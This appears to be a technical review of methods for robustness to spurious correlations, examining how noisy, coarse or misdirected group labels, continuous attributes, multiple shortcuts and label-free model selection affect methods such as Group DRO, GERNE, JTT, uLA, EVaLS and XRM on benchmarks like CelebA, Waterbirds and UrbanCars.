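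## Coarse, noisy and wrongly chosen groups

Many datasets have annotations that only partly match the spurious attribute. A hospital may record each patient's sex but not which X-rays show a chest drain. Annotators also make mistakes, and some attributes are quantities that someone must divide into categories. Methods that balance groups will still run on such labels, but they may balance the wrong groups.

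### A gap between the sexes with another cause

*Subgroups Matter for Robust Bias Mitigation* (Alloula, Jones and colleagues, 2025) bases its experiments on a real case. A chest X-ray classifier was more accurate for one sex than for the other, and researchers could not close the gap by balancing the data by sex or by manipulating sex-specific regions of the images. Later work found that men and women differed in how often their X-rays showed chest drains and ECG wires, which the classifier used as signs of disease. The classifier was equally accurate for both sexes on test data balanced for these artefacts.

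Alloula and colleagues built four datasets with this structure. Each has a class $Y$, a spurious attribute $A$ and a second attribute $S$.

| Dataset | Class $Y$ | Spurious attribute $A$ | Second attribute $S$ | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Even or odd digit | Background colour | Foreground colour | 60,000 |
| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | Fluid around the lungs | Pacemaker | Sex | 3,225 |
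| CelebA | Blond hair or not | Gender | Smiling | 12,500 |
| CivilComments | Toxic comment or not | Mention of gender | Mention of religion | 8,900 |

In the training data, $A$ matches the class in 95% of the examples with $S=0$ and 80% of those with $S=1$, which is 87.5% overall. In the test data, all eight combinations of $Y$, $A$ and $S$ are equally common.

A classifier that used only $A$ would be right on 95% of one $S$ group and 80% of the other, but its accuracy would be 87.5% for both values of $A$. Comparing subgroups on data like the training set would therefore show a large gap for $S$ and none for $A$, the actual cause. The ERM models came close to this pattern on validation data with the training proportions. The accuracy gap was 3 to 12 points between the $S$ groups and 0.5 to 6 points between the $A$ groups, and the $S$ gap was larger on every dataset.

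### Fifteen ways to form groups

Alloula and colleagues tested four methods. Group DRO and resampling reweight the groups, DomainInd gives each group its own output layer on top of a shared network, and CFair aligns the internal representations of different groups. They tried 15 groupings with the first two methods and 12 with the other two, kept all other settings the same, and trained 306 models in total. Their main measure was test AUC, the probability that a model gives a random positive example a higher score than a random negative one.

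Depending on the grouping, the AUC rose by more than 0.07 or fell by up to 0.08 compared with ERM, although a loss of 0.14 is also reported for CFair on MNIST. The reweighting methods improved on ERM when the groups combined $A$ with the class. They tended to do worse than ERM when the groups were based on $A$, $S$ or the class alone, on $S$ combined with the class, or on random assignment. The other two methods generally worked best with groups based on $A$ alone. An output layer that receives images with only one background colour can't use the background to tell the classes apart.

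Grouping by $S$, where the disparity was visible, lowered performance in 10 of the 16 combinations of dataset and method. It had no effect in four, and Alloula and colleagues do not describe the other two. They advise that it may be better not to intervene without information about the cause of a disparity.

Grouping by $S$ did not even help the worse-off $S$ group. The next table averages over the four datasets and the two reweighting methods.

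| Grouping | Accuracy on the worse $S$ group | Gap between $S$ groups |
|---|---|---|
| None (ERM) | 70.5% | 6.4 points |
| $S$ | 69.4% | 7.2 |
| $S$ and class | 69.9% | 7.4 |
| $A$ and class | 77.9% | 3.2 |
| $A$, $S$ and class | 79.2% | 2.0 |
| Random | 69.3% | 7.5 |

Results varied by about two points between runs, which is more than the one-point loss from grouping by $S$ but far less than the gain from grouping by $A$ and class. In this setting, balancing by pacemaker leads to more equal treatment of the sexes than balancing by sex.

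Finer groups made little difference. Alloula and colleagues split each group in two at random and found no clear effect. On CivilComments, they also replaced "mentions gender" with separate groups for men, other genders and no mention, and again saw no significant change. But they had built the correlation around the coarse attribute, so the finer labels added little information about it.

### What reweighting can restore

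Alloula and colleagues explain these results by the mixtures that each grouping allows. Weights on groups change how common each group is, but not what is inside it. For each grouping, they calculated how close reweighting can bring the training proportions to those of the test data, measured by the KL divergence:

| Grouping | Smallest KL divergence |
|---|---|
| No reweighting | 0.527 |
| $A$, $S$ or class alone, $S$ and class, or random | 0.527 |
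| $A$ and class | 0.113 |
| $A$, $S$ and class | 0 |

If the groups are the two values of $A$, minority examples make up 12.5% of each group, so no weighting of the groups changes their share. If the groups are the values of $S$, minority examples make up 5% of one and 20% of the other, so they cannot exceed 20% of the mixture. Grouping by $A$ and class separates the minority from the majority and allows a minority share of 50%.

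The remaining 0.113 arises because four fifths of the minority examples have $S=1$. After balancing by $A$ and class, $A$ still agrees with the class in 73% of the examples with $S=0$ but 36% of those with $S=1$. A network could exploit this by using both attributes. The pattern involves $A$, $S$ and the class together. Alloula and colleagues describe it as a correlation between $S$ and the class, but with their proportions $S$ is equally common in both classes.

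Across the datasets, the divergence correlated strongly with test AUC, with coefficients between 0.73 and 0.97. The evidence is weaker than these coefficients suggest, because nearly all the groupings have a divergence close to either 0.527 or 0.113, and the correlation mostly compares these two clusters. The account explains why grouping by $S$ doesn't help, but not why it does worse than ERM, which has the same divergence. Alloula and colleagues suspect that the methods are somewhat worse than ERM when both train on the same mixture.

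Their theoretical argument bounds the test error by the training error plus $\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}/2}$. When the KL divergence is 0.527, the second term is 51%, so the bound guarantees nothing better than guessing between two classes. At 0.113, the term is 24%. The published values measure the divergence from the test to the training distribution, but the formula printed with them has the opposite direction and would give 0.344 for the raw data and 0.098 for $A$ and class. The bound holds either way. Alloula and colleagues acknowledge that using the calculation to choose groups requires knowing the spurious attribute and the proportions in the test data.

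They also tested JTT by choosing its settings with different groupings of the validation data. On CheXpert, ERM had an AUC of 0.740. JTT reached 0.791 when they grouped by $A$ and class, 0.734 with no validation groups and 0.682 with groups by $A$, $S$ and class. On CelebA the grouping hardly mattered. The choice of groups can therefore affect JTT, but its performance did not follow the divergences. Grouping by $S$ also gave 0.791 on CheXpert, and the grouping with zero divergence gave the worst result there. The CheXpert dataset had only 3,225 images, so its smallest groups may have been too small for reliable selection.

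### A calculation: extrapolating from two mixed pools

GERNE's extrapolation can in principle go beyond the 20% limit. The following is a calculation from Alloula and colleagues' proportions, not a reported experiment. Suppose that only $S$ is known, so that each class consists of a pool with 5% minority examples and a pool with 20%. A mixture with half minority examples requires a weight $w$ on the second pool such that

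$$0.20\,w + 0.05\,(1-w) = 0.5, \qquad \text{so } w = 3 \text{ and } 1-w = -2.$$

| | Pool with 20%, times 3 | Pool with 5%, times −2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minority | 0.60 | −0.10 | 0.50 |
| Majority | 2.40 | −1.90 | 0.50 |

As an update, this is $g_{20} + 2\,(g_{20} - g_5)$, which has the form of GERNE's step with $\beta = 2$. But GERNE's own sampling rule would not produce it, because each class in these datasets is split evenly between the two values of $S$. The "less biased" batch therefore has the same composition as the biased one for every $c$, and someone would have to specify which pool is less biased.

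As with any use of negative weights, the calculation also requires both the minority and the majority examples in one pool to resemble their counterparts in the other. This similarity is doubtful when $S$ is the patient's sex. Every patient in the 5% pool has a negative weight, so a network that can recognise sex from an X-ray could lower its loss by diagnosing one sex correctly and the other incorrectly.

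The weights depend on the exact minority shares too. If the second pool contained 15% minority examples instead of 20%, the same weights would give a mixture with 35%. Estimating the shares requires at least a small sample with labels for $A$.

Finally, the update is noisy. If single-example gradients have variance $\sigma^2$ and each pool supplies $n$ examples, the variance of the update is $(9+4)\,\sigma^2/n$, which is 26 times that of a balanced batch of $2n$ examples. Dividing the examples between the pools in the ratio 3 to 2 lowers the factor only to 25, so an update from 256 images would be about as noisy as one from a balanced batch of 10.

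Even correctly labelled groups can differ between training and deployment. Jo, Kim and Chae (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets*, point out that a few minority examples may represent their group poorly. They extend Group DRO to guard against shifts within each group, up to a distance of $\epsilon/\sqrt{n_g}$ in the network's feature space, where $n_g$ is the number of training examples in the group. On Waterbirds, this distance would be about eight times as large for the 56 waterbirds on land as for the 3,498 landbirds on land. They report that existing methods failed when the only change was how the minority examples were divided between training and test data.

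### Errors in the group labels

Stromberg, Ayyagari and colleagues (2024), in *Robustness to Subpopulation Shift with Domain Label Noise*, analysed what happens when the label for the spurious attribute is wrong with probability $p$. Suppose that the true minority share of a class is $m$. The share of examples labelled as minority is then $m' = (1-p)\,m + p\,(1-m)$, and by their formula, balancing the labelled groups gives a true minority share of

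$$\frac12\left[\frac{(1-p)\,m}{m'} + \frac{p\,m}{1-m'}\right].$$

| Wrong attribute labels | $m$ = 1% | $m$ = 5% | $m$ = 12.5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1% | 25% | 42% | 47% |
| 5% | 8% | 25% | 37% |
| 10% | 4% | 16% | 29% |
| 20% | 2% | 9% | 20% |
| 50% | 1% | 5% | 12.5% |

Errors in group labels affect small minorities most, because even a low error rate moves many majority examples into the labelled minority. With a 5% minority and 5% errors, half the examples labelled as minority belong to the majority. Stromberg and colleagues prove for a simplified linear model that worst-group accuracy falls smoothly towards that of ERM as the error rate $p$ approaches one half, and that noise harms subsampling and reweighting equally if data are unlimited.

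Their experiments retrained only the last layer of a network. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy fell steeply for all the methods that used group labels, and RAD, which doesn't use them, did better at a 10% error rate. On MultiNLI, the methods that used group labels had lost most of their advantage over ordinary retraining at that error rate. The errors hardly mattered on Waterbirds, but this isn't evidence of robustness, because the retraining images came from the validation set, where the backgrounds are already balanced, and for $m = 50\%$ the formula gives 50% at every error rate.

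Stromberg and colleagues conclude that ignoring group labels is safest when the labels may be noisy. Their advice applies only to training labels, because they tuned RAD on held-out data with correct group labels.

Alloula and colleagues appear more optimistic. In their experiments, Group DRO and resampling deteriorated once more than 10% of the group labels were noisy, but still beat ERM at 50%. DomainInd and CFair often fell below ERM at every noise level. Most of the disagreement with Stromberg and colleagues comes from the definition of noise. In the calculation behind Alloula and colleagues' divergences, 50% noise means that half of each group is correct and the other half is replaced with a random draw from the training data. Resampling then gives a minority share of 31%, about the same as with 10% wrong labels in Stromberg and colleagues' sense.

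A small set of correct group labels can help. One method in *Robust Optimization for Fairness with Noisy Protected Groups* (2020) uses them to estimate how often each true group receives each noisy label, and reweights the data accordingly. Another guards against every group distribution within a given distance of the noisy one, and doesn't need an estimate for each pair of true and noisy groups.

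*SpurCon* (2026), a study of medical images, uses 20 hand-labelled examples of each value of the spurious attribute to estimate the labels of the remaining images. The method still beat its baseline when 20% of the hand labels were wrong. Errors introduced after the estimation step lowered worst-group accuracy more. This difference would make sense if the method estimates labels by comparing each image with the average of the labelled examples for each value, because a few symmetric errors bring the two averages closer together but don't move the midpoint between them.

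### Cutting a continuous attribute in two

Group-based methods need categories, but some spurious attributes are continuous. Asaad, Shadaydeh and Denzler dealt with one, the amount of tissue in an image patch, in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Patch-wise Tumor Classification on High-Resolution Multimodal Images* (November 2025). They divided large microscope images into small patches and labelled a patch positive if it contained at least one pixel of tumour. Tumour patches tended to contain a lot of tissue, while most other patches were largely empty background, so a network could use the amount of tissue as a shortcut.

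To apply GERNE, they called a patch "large tissue" if tissue covered at least a fraction $\tau$ of it, and "small tissue" otherwise. The group labels came from existing segmentation masks that label every pixel, so they tested GERNE with known groups rather than pseudo-groups. The table shows the test results for two values of $\tau$, averaged over three runs. Class-balanced accuracy is the average of the two classes' accuracies.

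| Method | Score used for selection | Worst group, $\tau = 0.1$ | Class-balanced, $\tau = 0.1$ | Worst group, $\tau = 0.03$ | Class-balanced, $\tau = 0.03$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | Class-balanced accuracy | 63.75 | 93.51 | 48.94 | 93.47 |
| ERM | Worst-group accuracy | 73.54 | 92.30 | 69.46 | 92.94 |
| GERNE | Worst-group accuracy | 80.93 | 90.90 | 76.40 | 88.63 |

GERNE raised worst-group accuracy by about 7 points at both cut-offs compared with ERM selected in the same way, but class-balanced accuracy fell by 1.4 points at the higher cut-off and 4.3 at the lower one. Selecting ERM by worst-group accuracy added 9.8 and 20.5 points, more than GERNE did. The study does not include resampling or Group DRO, so it does not show whether extrapolation improved on plain balancing.

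The cut-off also affects the measured worst-group accuracy. The ERM models in the first row are trained and selected without it, and their class-balanced accuracy is practically the same at both cut-offs, but their worst-group accuracy differs by 15 points. Lowering the cut-off leaves only the patches with the least tissue in the small-tissue group. A tumour patch with very little tissue also has very little tumour to detect, so part of the low accuracy may come from the difficulty of these patches rather than reliance on a shortcut.

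Splitting a continuous attribute into two categories and balancing the groups does not remove all of its correlation with the class. Suppose, for example, that the tissue share $r$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and that a patch contains a tumour with probability $r$. Predicting "tumour" whenever $r$ exceeds one half is right 75% of the time. Cutting the attribute at one half and balancing the four groups lowers this to 50%. But moving the rule's threshold to three quarters gives 58%, and using a threshold of one quarter for small-tissue patches and three quarters for large-tissue patches gives 67%. More categories would reduce the remaining correlation, but each needs enough examples of both classes. Asaad and colleagues leave methods for continuous attributes to future work.

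### Two pseudo-groups and several spurious features

Real images often contain more than one spurious feature, and even one annotated attribute may stand for several. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) notes that a network has to infer gender in CelebA from many simpler features of a face.

*A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (Li, Evtimov and colleagues, 2022) introduced UrbanCars, a dataset of urban and country cars. In its training set, the background and the nearby object each match the class 95% of the time, independently of each other. Each class therefore contains four groups, but GERNE without group labels divides it into only two pseudo-groups. The next table shows the calculated effect of weighting two pseudo-groups equally if the sorting were perfect.

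| Features that disagree with the class | Training data | Split by background | Split by "any disagreement" | Fully balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 90.25% | 47.5% | 50.0% | 25% |
| Background only | 4.75% | 47.5% | 24.4% | 25% |
| Object only | 4.75% | 2.5% | 24.4% | 25% |
| Both | 0.25% | 2.5% | 1.3% | 25% |

If the biased model relies only on the background, the pseudo-groups balance the background, but the object still agrees with the class 95% of the time. If the pseudo-minority contains every image with a misleading feature, each feature still agrees with the class 74% of the time, and images where both mislead remain rare. When each of the four groups falls entirely within one pseudo-group, no choice of weights balances them fully, because the groups have three different sizes and there are only two weights. Ten-class Colored MNIST avoids this problem because its nine rare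 colours are about equally rare.

The biased model may also rely on different features at different points in training. Li, Evtimov and colleagues measured how often an ERM model's predictions matched the label for each feature on balanced validation images. After one epoch, the predictions matched the background 82.6% of the time and the object 60.6%. After two epochs, both figures were about 71%. This explains why JTT's remaining dependence switched from the object to the background when its first stage lasted one epoch longer.

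### Correcting one shortcut can strengthen another

The same problem occurs with accurate labels if they cover only one of the features. The table shows the change in accuracy on UrbanCars, in percentage points, relative to the training mix of images, when one or both features are misleading.

| Method | Features with labels | Background misleads | Object misleads | Both mislead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
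| ERM | None in training | −15.3 | −11.2 | −69.2 |
| Group DRO | Both | −10.9 | −3.6 | −16.4 |
| Group DRO | Background | −4.2 | −26.9 | −56.5 |
| Group DRO | Object | −31.4 | −0.5 | −54.9 |
| Subsampling | Both | −4.7 | −0.3 | −6.3 |
| Subsampling | Background | +1.3 | −36.4 | −35.8 |
| Subsampling | Object | −60.2 | +2.5 | −62.4 |

With labels for the background alone, Group DRO nearly removed the drop in accuracy from a misleading background but more than doubled the drop from a misleading object. Subsampling showed the same pattern more strongly. With labels for both background and object, subsampling had only small drops in every case, but its accuracy on the training mix fell to 71.1%. When the smallest group is this rare, cutting all groups to the same size leaves only 1% of the training images.

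*Peel, Don't Whack* (Alavi, 2026) gives a condition for this effect in a linear model with independent features. A feature that agrees with the class with probability $\rho$ has strength $s = \log\frac{\rho}{1-\rho}$. The model is right if the features that point to the correct class have a greater total strength than those that point to the wrong one. Making the model ignore a feature removes that feature's strength from the comparison.

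Suppose the core feature agrees with the class 90% of the time (a strength of 2.2) and two spurious features each agree with it 95% of the time (a strength of 2.9 each).

| Which features mislead | Uses both spurious features | Ignores the background | Ignores both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object only | 2.2 | −0.7 | 2.2 |
| Background and object | −3.7 | −0.7 | 2.2 |

The model at first classifies images with a misleading object correctly, because the background happens to support the right answer. Once it ignores the background, the object outweighs the core feature and the model misclassifies these images. The worst group still improves, from −3.7 to −0.7, and Alavi proves that in this model ignoring more spurious features never lowers worst-group accuracy. The model doesn't always have to ignore all of them, as long as the core feature is stronger than the remaining spurious features combined.

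Group DRO's results on UrbanCars fit this account. When it had labels for only one feature, its accuracy fell on images where only the other feature was misleading and rose on images where both were. Subsampling's results fit too, although its gains on images with two misleading features were much smaller when it had labels only for the object.

Alavi tested the theory on photographs by adding a watermark to Waterbirds as a second spurious feature. The method randomizes a feature by editing the training images instead of reweighting them. Randomizing the background raised worst-group accuracy from 66.5% to 93.4%, but accuracy on images where only the watermark misled fell from 97.3% to 93.5%. Randomizing both features gave a worst-group accuracy of 98.2%. In another experiment, with eight artificial shortcuts, removing four lowered accuracy by 42 points on images where only the other four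 misled.

Natural images provide some evidence as well. Li, Evtimov and colleagues noticed that many ImageNet training photographs of cartons have a Chinese watermark. Adding a similar watermark to every validation image lowered a standard network's accuracy from 76.1% to 49.4%. When they retrained the last layer on images with altered textures, the network relied less on texture, but the watermark now raised its accuracy on cartons by 36 points instead of 30. That difference is three images, since ImageNet has 50 validation images per class. Many of the other changes they measured on ImageNet are also small, so the evidence from UrbanCars is much stronger.

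Their own method, Last Layer Ensemble, trains a separate last layer for each kind of edited image, such as images with a changed background. Another classifier estimates which kind of change a new image shows and weights the layers' predictions accordingly. On UrbanCars, accuracy fell by only 2.1 points with a misleading background, 2.7 with a misleading object and 5.9 with both. The method needs no labels for individual images, but somebody has to know which shortcuts to edit.

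## Choosing settings when no group labels exist

A method can train without group labels and still need them to choose its hyperparameters. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2024), in *Out of Spuriousity*, point out that SPARE and SELF both tune their settings on validation data with group labels. *Spurious Correlation-Aware Embedding Regularization for Worst-Group Robustness* (2025) uses worst-group accuracy to select the final checkpoint of every method it compares, including methods designed to work without group labels. This treats the methods equally, but it doesn't show how well they would perform if no group labels were available.

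They may do much worse. Pezeshki, Bouchacourt and colleagues (2023), in *Discovering Environments with XRM*, collected worst-group accuracies for three methods with and without group labels in the validation data:

| Method | Waterbirds, with / without | CelebA, with / without | MultiNLI, with / without |
|---|---|---|---|
| JTT | 86.7 / 71.2 | 81.1 / 48.3 | 72.6 / 65.1 |
| LfF | 78.0 / 75.0 | 77.2 / 53.0 | 70.2 / 57.3 |
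| EIIL | 78.7 / 64.5 | 77.8 / 41.7 | 70.0 / 64.7 |

The figures come from several papers, so differences in set-up explain part of the gaps. But without validation labels, all three methods scored below ERM's 54.3% on CelebA and 67.9% on MultiNLI.

### What GERNE has to choose

With pseudo-groups, GERNE needs values for $c$, $\beta$ and the threshold $t$, settings for the biased model, and a stopping point. Asaad and colleagues shorten this list for the three larger benchmarks by fixing $c$ and deriving the biased model's weight decay and learning rate from those of the final model. That leaves $\beta$, $t$ and the stopping point, plus a dropout rate on CivilComments. The score that chooses among the candidates depends on the available labels:

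| Group labels | Score |
|---|---|
| Training and validation data | Worst-group accuracy on the test set |
| Validation data only | Worst-group accuracy on the validation set |
| None | Worst-class accuracy on the validation set |

Worst-class accuracy is the accuracy on the class where the classifier does worst, so it requires only class labels.

Average accuracy over the classes is a strange choice of criterion for selecting the biased model on Waterbirds. If Asaad and colleagues compute it on the validation set, where each class is split evenly between the two backgrounds, a model that uses only the background scores 50%. The criterion then favours a "biased" model that uses the bird. Only the strong weight decay and low learning rate encourage the model to rely on the background.

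### Results without any group labels

Removing the validation labels hardly affects GERNE on Waterbirds but costs it 12 points on CelebA and 8 on CivilComments. These are the worst-group accuracies that Asaad and colleagues report:

| Method | Validation group labels | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GERNE | Yes | 90.21 ± 0.42 | 86.28 ± 0.12 | 71.00 ± 0.33 |
| GERNE | No | 89.88 ± 0.67 | 74.24 ± 2.51 | 63.10 ± 0.22 |
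| ERM | No | 69.10 ± 4.70 | 57.60 ± 0.80 | 63.20 ± 1.20 |
| Resampling by class | No | 70.00 ± 1.00 | 74.10 ± 2.20 | 61.00 ± 0.60 |
| DFR | No | 89.00 ± 0.20 | 73.70 ± 0.80 | 64.40 ± 0.10 |

On CelebA, GERNE without group labels matches sampling the two classes equally often, which uses neither pseudo-groups nor extrapolation. On CivilComments, it no longer outperforms ERM, and a milder form of class reweighting reaches 68.60%.

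Model selection alone can cause a drop this large, as it did for Group DRO on CelebA. In Yang and colleagues' benchmark, class reweighting also falls from 81.5% to 69.6% on CelebA and from 69.9% to 59.3% on CivilComments without group labels in the validation set. Model selection probably caused GERNE's drops too.

Asaad and colleagues attribute the contrast between Waterbirds and CelebA to their validation sets. Most blond people in CelebA's validation set are women, so accuracy on the blond class mainly reflects the majority group. In the Waterbirds validation set, each background makes up half of each class, so a model that fails on one background loses a lot of class accuracy. Building such a validation set requires knowing the background of every image, so a user without any group information should not expect the 89.88% result on Waterbirds.

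### How worst-class accuracy can prefer the more biased model

Suppose that men make up 6% of the blond faces in the validation set, roughly as in CelebA, and half of the others. Model A relies heavily on gender and model B much less. The accuracies are invented:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Blond women | 94% | 89% |
| Blond men | 45% | 82% |
| Women who are not blond | 94% | 91% |
| Men who are not blond | 99% | 94% |
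| Accuracy on the blond class | 91.1% | 88.6% |
| Accuracy on the other class | 96.5% | 92.5% |
| Worst-class accuracy | 91.1% | 88.6% |
| Worst-group accuracy | 45% | 82% |

Worst-class accuracy selects model A, although model B is 37 points better on blond men. With these proportions, losing one point on blond women cancels a gain of almost 16 points on blond men. If half of the blond faces were men, accuracy on the blond class would be 69.5% for model A and 85.5% for model B, and the criterion would select model B.

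Yang and colleagues nevertheless call worst-class accuracy "surprisingly effective". Averaged over six datasets, choosing by it gave a worst-group accuracy 1.8 points below that of an ideal choice, while choosing by average accuracy gave one 15.0 points below. On CelebA the gaps were 5.0 and 18.6 points. Average accuracy does badly there partly because blond people are a small class, a problem that worst-class accuracy addresses. But this comparison varied only the stopping point within each training run. GERNE's search also covers $\beta$ and $t$, which directly control how much weight the minority receives, so there are more chances to pick a biased model when choosing by worst-class accuracy.

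### Selection on the test set

Asaad and colleagues select settings on the test set when groups are known, and say that this follows the benchmark. The benchmark's main text describes selection on the validation set, but its appendix describes the test-set score as an oracle for the known-group setting.

The published ERM results agree with the appendix. ERM never uses group labels in training, yet its worst-group accuracy on CelebA is 62.6% in the known-group setting and 57.6% in the other two. Its training is the same in all three settings, so the five-point difference presumably comes from the selection score. GERNE and its competitors therefore had the same advantage, which makes the comparison fairer, but all the known-group figures are higher than a user without the test labels should expect.

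Training GERNE only on CelebA's labelled validation set gives another estimate of the effect. Accuracy fell from 90.97% when settings were selected on the test set to 88.63% when they were selected by cross-validation, though part of this drop is due to the cross-validated run having a third less training data.

The cross-validated figure is higher than both DFR's 86.30% and the 86.28% that GERNE reached when it trained on the full training set with pseudo-groups and used the validation labels only for selection. On CelebA, then, training on about 13,000 images with correct group labels worked better than training on 162,770 with guessed ones. Pezeshki and colleagues make a similar objection to methods that infer groups but tune on labelled data, since anyone with such data could simply use it to retrain the last layer.

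### Noise in the selection score

Even with correct group labels, selection is unreliable if the smallest group is tiny. If blond men are as common in CelebA's validation set as in its training set, each third of the validation set contains about 56 of them. At an accuracy near 89%, the standard error for this group is about 4 points, which is larger than many of the differences between settings.

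*ShakyPrepend* (2026) reports simulations of this problem. Tuning on the worst group's loss improved that group's result when data was plentiful, but became unreliable with only 260 training points per run. The paper recommends tuning on the overall loss in such cases. That advice would not suit CelebA, where average accuracy is a poor guide to accuracy on blond men.

Inferred group labels can also make model selection less reliable. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* reports that on the Follicles dataset, validation and test scores were only loosely related even with true labels for the spurious attribute. With labels inferred by SpRAy, a method that clusters explanations of a network's predictions, selection was about as arbitrary as picking a model at random. SpRAy may have found a different spurious correlation from the annotated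 one. Group DRO and DFR suffered less because they have few settings to search, which favours simple methods when the selection score is poor.

### Validation groups from a biased classifier

Several methods replace the missing validation labels with inferred groups. uLA, from Tsirigotis, Monteiro and colleagues (2023), in *Group Robust Classification Without Any Group Information*, starts with a network trained by self-supervision, which learns features from images without class labels. A linear classifier on these fixed features serves as the biased model. uLA sorts the validation images into cells by their true class $y$ and the biased model's prediction $b$, then averages a candidate's accuracy over the cells:

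$$\frac{1}{K^2}\sum_{y,b} \mathrm{acc}(y, b).$$

When there are few classes, it uses the lowest cell accuracy instead. If the biased model classified Waterbirds images purely by background, the four cells would be exactly the four groups.

The biased model must not fit its training set too closely. An ordinary supervised network may fit it completely, and the validation score then behaves like accuracy on data with the training set's group proportions. A linear classifier can't memorize as much. On Corrupted CIFAR-10 with 1% minority examples, the correlation between the validation score and group-balanced test accuracy was 0.82 with the self-supervised features and 0.69 with a supervised network, though the 95% confidence intervals overlap slightly.

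One weakness is that uLA also uses the score to tune how long the biased model trains, so two candidates may be scored on different cells. A biased model whose mistakes are random would produce cells with ordinary proportions, and a biased final classifier would score well on them.

The final network starts from the self-supervised one. During training, uLA adds $\eta \log p(y \mid b)$ to the network's output for each class, where $\eta$ sets the strength of the correction. This leaves the network little to learn from the shortcut, much as in TCSL-CS. Pretraining and this correction both contribute to uLA's accuracy, so its results do not measure the selection rule alone.

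### EVaLS

*Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation* (Ghaznavi, Asadollahzadeh et al., 2024) proposes EVaLS, which divides the validation data into two parts. From one part, it takes the $k$ highest-loss and $k$ lowest-loss images of each class under an ERM model and retrains the last layer on them. EIIL splits the other part into two environments, and EVaLS divides each of these by class. It chooses $k$ and the other settings by the worst accuracy over the resulting environments.

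Whether taking the two extremes can balance the groups depends on how well the ERM model separates them. Ghaznavi and colleagues analyse a class in which the model's outputs for minority and majority images follow normal distributions with means $\mu$ and standard deviations $\sigma$. If the majority's outputs are more spread out, balance requires a minority share of at least

$$\mathrm{sigmoid}\left(-\frac{(\mu_{maj}-\mu_{min})^2}{2(\sigma_{maj}^2-\sigma_{min}^2)} - \log\frac{\sigma_{maj}}{\sigma_{min}}\right).$$

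If the minority makes up 5% of the data and the standard deviations are 2 for the majority and 1 for the minority, the group means must be at least 3.7 apart. An ERM model that hardly uses the background would not separate the groups that far.

EVaLS, which selects settings using environments inferred by EIIL, reached a worst-group accuracy of 88.4% on Waterbirds, 85.3% on CelebA and 82.1% on UrbanCars. Selecting with true validation groups instead gave 89.4%, 84.6% and 83.5%, so using inferred environments lowered accuracy by at most 1.4 points. On datasets with spurious correlations, EIIL's environments differed in their minority share by an average of 28.7 percentage points. In the minority class of CivilComments the difference was only 0.8 points, which is why Ghaznavi and colleagues consider that dataset outside the method's scope. EVaLS would therefore probably not repair GERNE's loss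 on CivilComments.

Inferred environments can work better than true labels for the wrong attribute. In one test, each image had two spurious features, a colour and a style (digit or item of clothing), and only the style was labelled. EVaLS did better without these labels than when it used them for selection, because a score based on style doesn't penalize reliance on colour.

### XRM

XRM chooses the settings of its biased models by a different signal. It trains two networks, each on a random half of the training data, and lets each predict the labels of the half it has not seen. If a network confidently contradicts a label, XRM may replace the label with the prediction for the rest of training. With $n$ classes and a confidence of $p$ in the predicted class, the probability of replacement is

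$$\frac{n}{n-1}\left(p - \frac1n\right),$$

which is 0.8 for two classes and $p = 0.9$. The replacements make the networks increasingly dependent on the shortcut. XRM selects the settings that end with the most changed labels, and puts every training or validation image that either network misclassifies in the minority environment. Since each network judges images it did not train on, memorization is less of a problem and early stopping is unnecessary.

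Group DRO with XRM's groups averaged 80.4% worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds, CelebA, MultiNLI and CivilComments. It averaged 80.5% with human labels and 67.7% with class labels only. These gains combine better training groups with better selection. The ERM results of Pezeshki and colleagues separate the two, since ERM's training ignores groups:

| Groups used to select the ERM model | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments | MetaShift | Average of seven datasets |
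|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classes only | 54.3 | 67.9 | 67.2 | 64.2 | 58.3 |
| XRM's groups | 58.6 | 69.1 | 64.7 | 71.7 | 60.1 |
| Human labels | 55.1 | 72.0 | 74.0 | 69.8 | 60.8 |

On average, selecting models with XRM's groups achieves most of the gain from human group labels, but on CivilComments it leads to a worse model than selecting with the classes. Mislabeled examples would also inflate the count of changed labels.

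### The easy-feature assumption again

A score based on a biased model's mistakes is higher for classifiers that ignore whatever that model uses. In the two-class coloured digits, shape agrees with the label 75% of the time and colour 85%. If the biased model uses colour, a classifier that uses only colour is always right in two of uLA's cells and always wrong in the other two, so its average is 50%. A classifier that uses only shape gets 75% in every cell. uLA's score is therefore higher for the shape classifier, even if colour is the core feature. EVaLS also favours shape if its ERM model uses colour, because EIIL then splits the images by whether colour agrees with the label.

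Pezeshki and colleagues tested XRM on four versions of this dataset. The table shows test accuracy when the spurious feature agrees with the label only 10% of the time:

| Core feature | Core agrees in training | Spurious agrees in training | ERM | Group DRO with XRM's groups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 75% | 85% | 37% | 71% |
| Shape | 85% | 75% | 67% | 82% |
| Colour | 75% | 85% | 75% | 40% |
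| Colour | 85% | 75% | 85% | 57% |

XRM helps whenever the core feature is harder to learn than the spurious feature and hurts whenever it is easier, regardless of which feature predicts the label better. Lin and colleagues' theorem implies that a user cannot determine which case applies from the training data alone.

uLA and XRM thus bring back the belief that the spurious feature is easy. EVaLS needs a slightly different premise. It starts from a fully trained model, so the spurious feature need not be the first one learned, but the finished model must rely on it. Ghaznavi and colleagues say openly that their aim is to correct a model's reliance on its shortcuts, not to identify spurious features from data alone.

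PRUSC, the method of Le and colleagues, also starts from a fully trained network. It clusters the network's features and extracts a subnetwork in which images of the same class from different clusters lie closer together. Its premise is that spurious attributes shape the clusters. PRUSC has fewer settings to choose, because it uses eight clusters and removes about half of the network's parameters in all the main experiments.

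None of the methods in the next table used group labels for training or selection.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| GERNE | 89.9 | 74.2 |
| uLA | 86.1 | 86.5 |
| EVaLS | 88.4 | 85.3 |
| Group DRO with XRM's groups | 88.1 | 89.1 |
| PRUSC | 82.5 | 89.7 |

The set-ups differ, but the gap of at least 11 points on CelebA is large. GERNE's biased model could sort the validation images too, not just the training images, which would give GERNE a score of the same kind. Asaad and colleagues report no such experiment.

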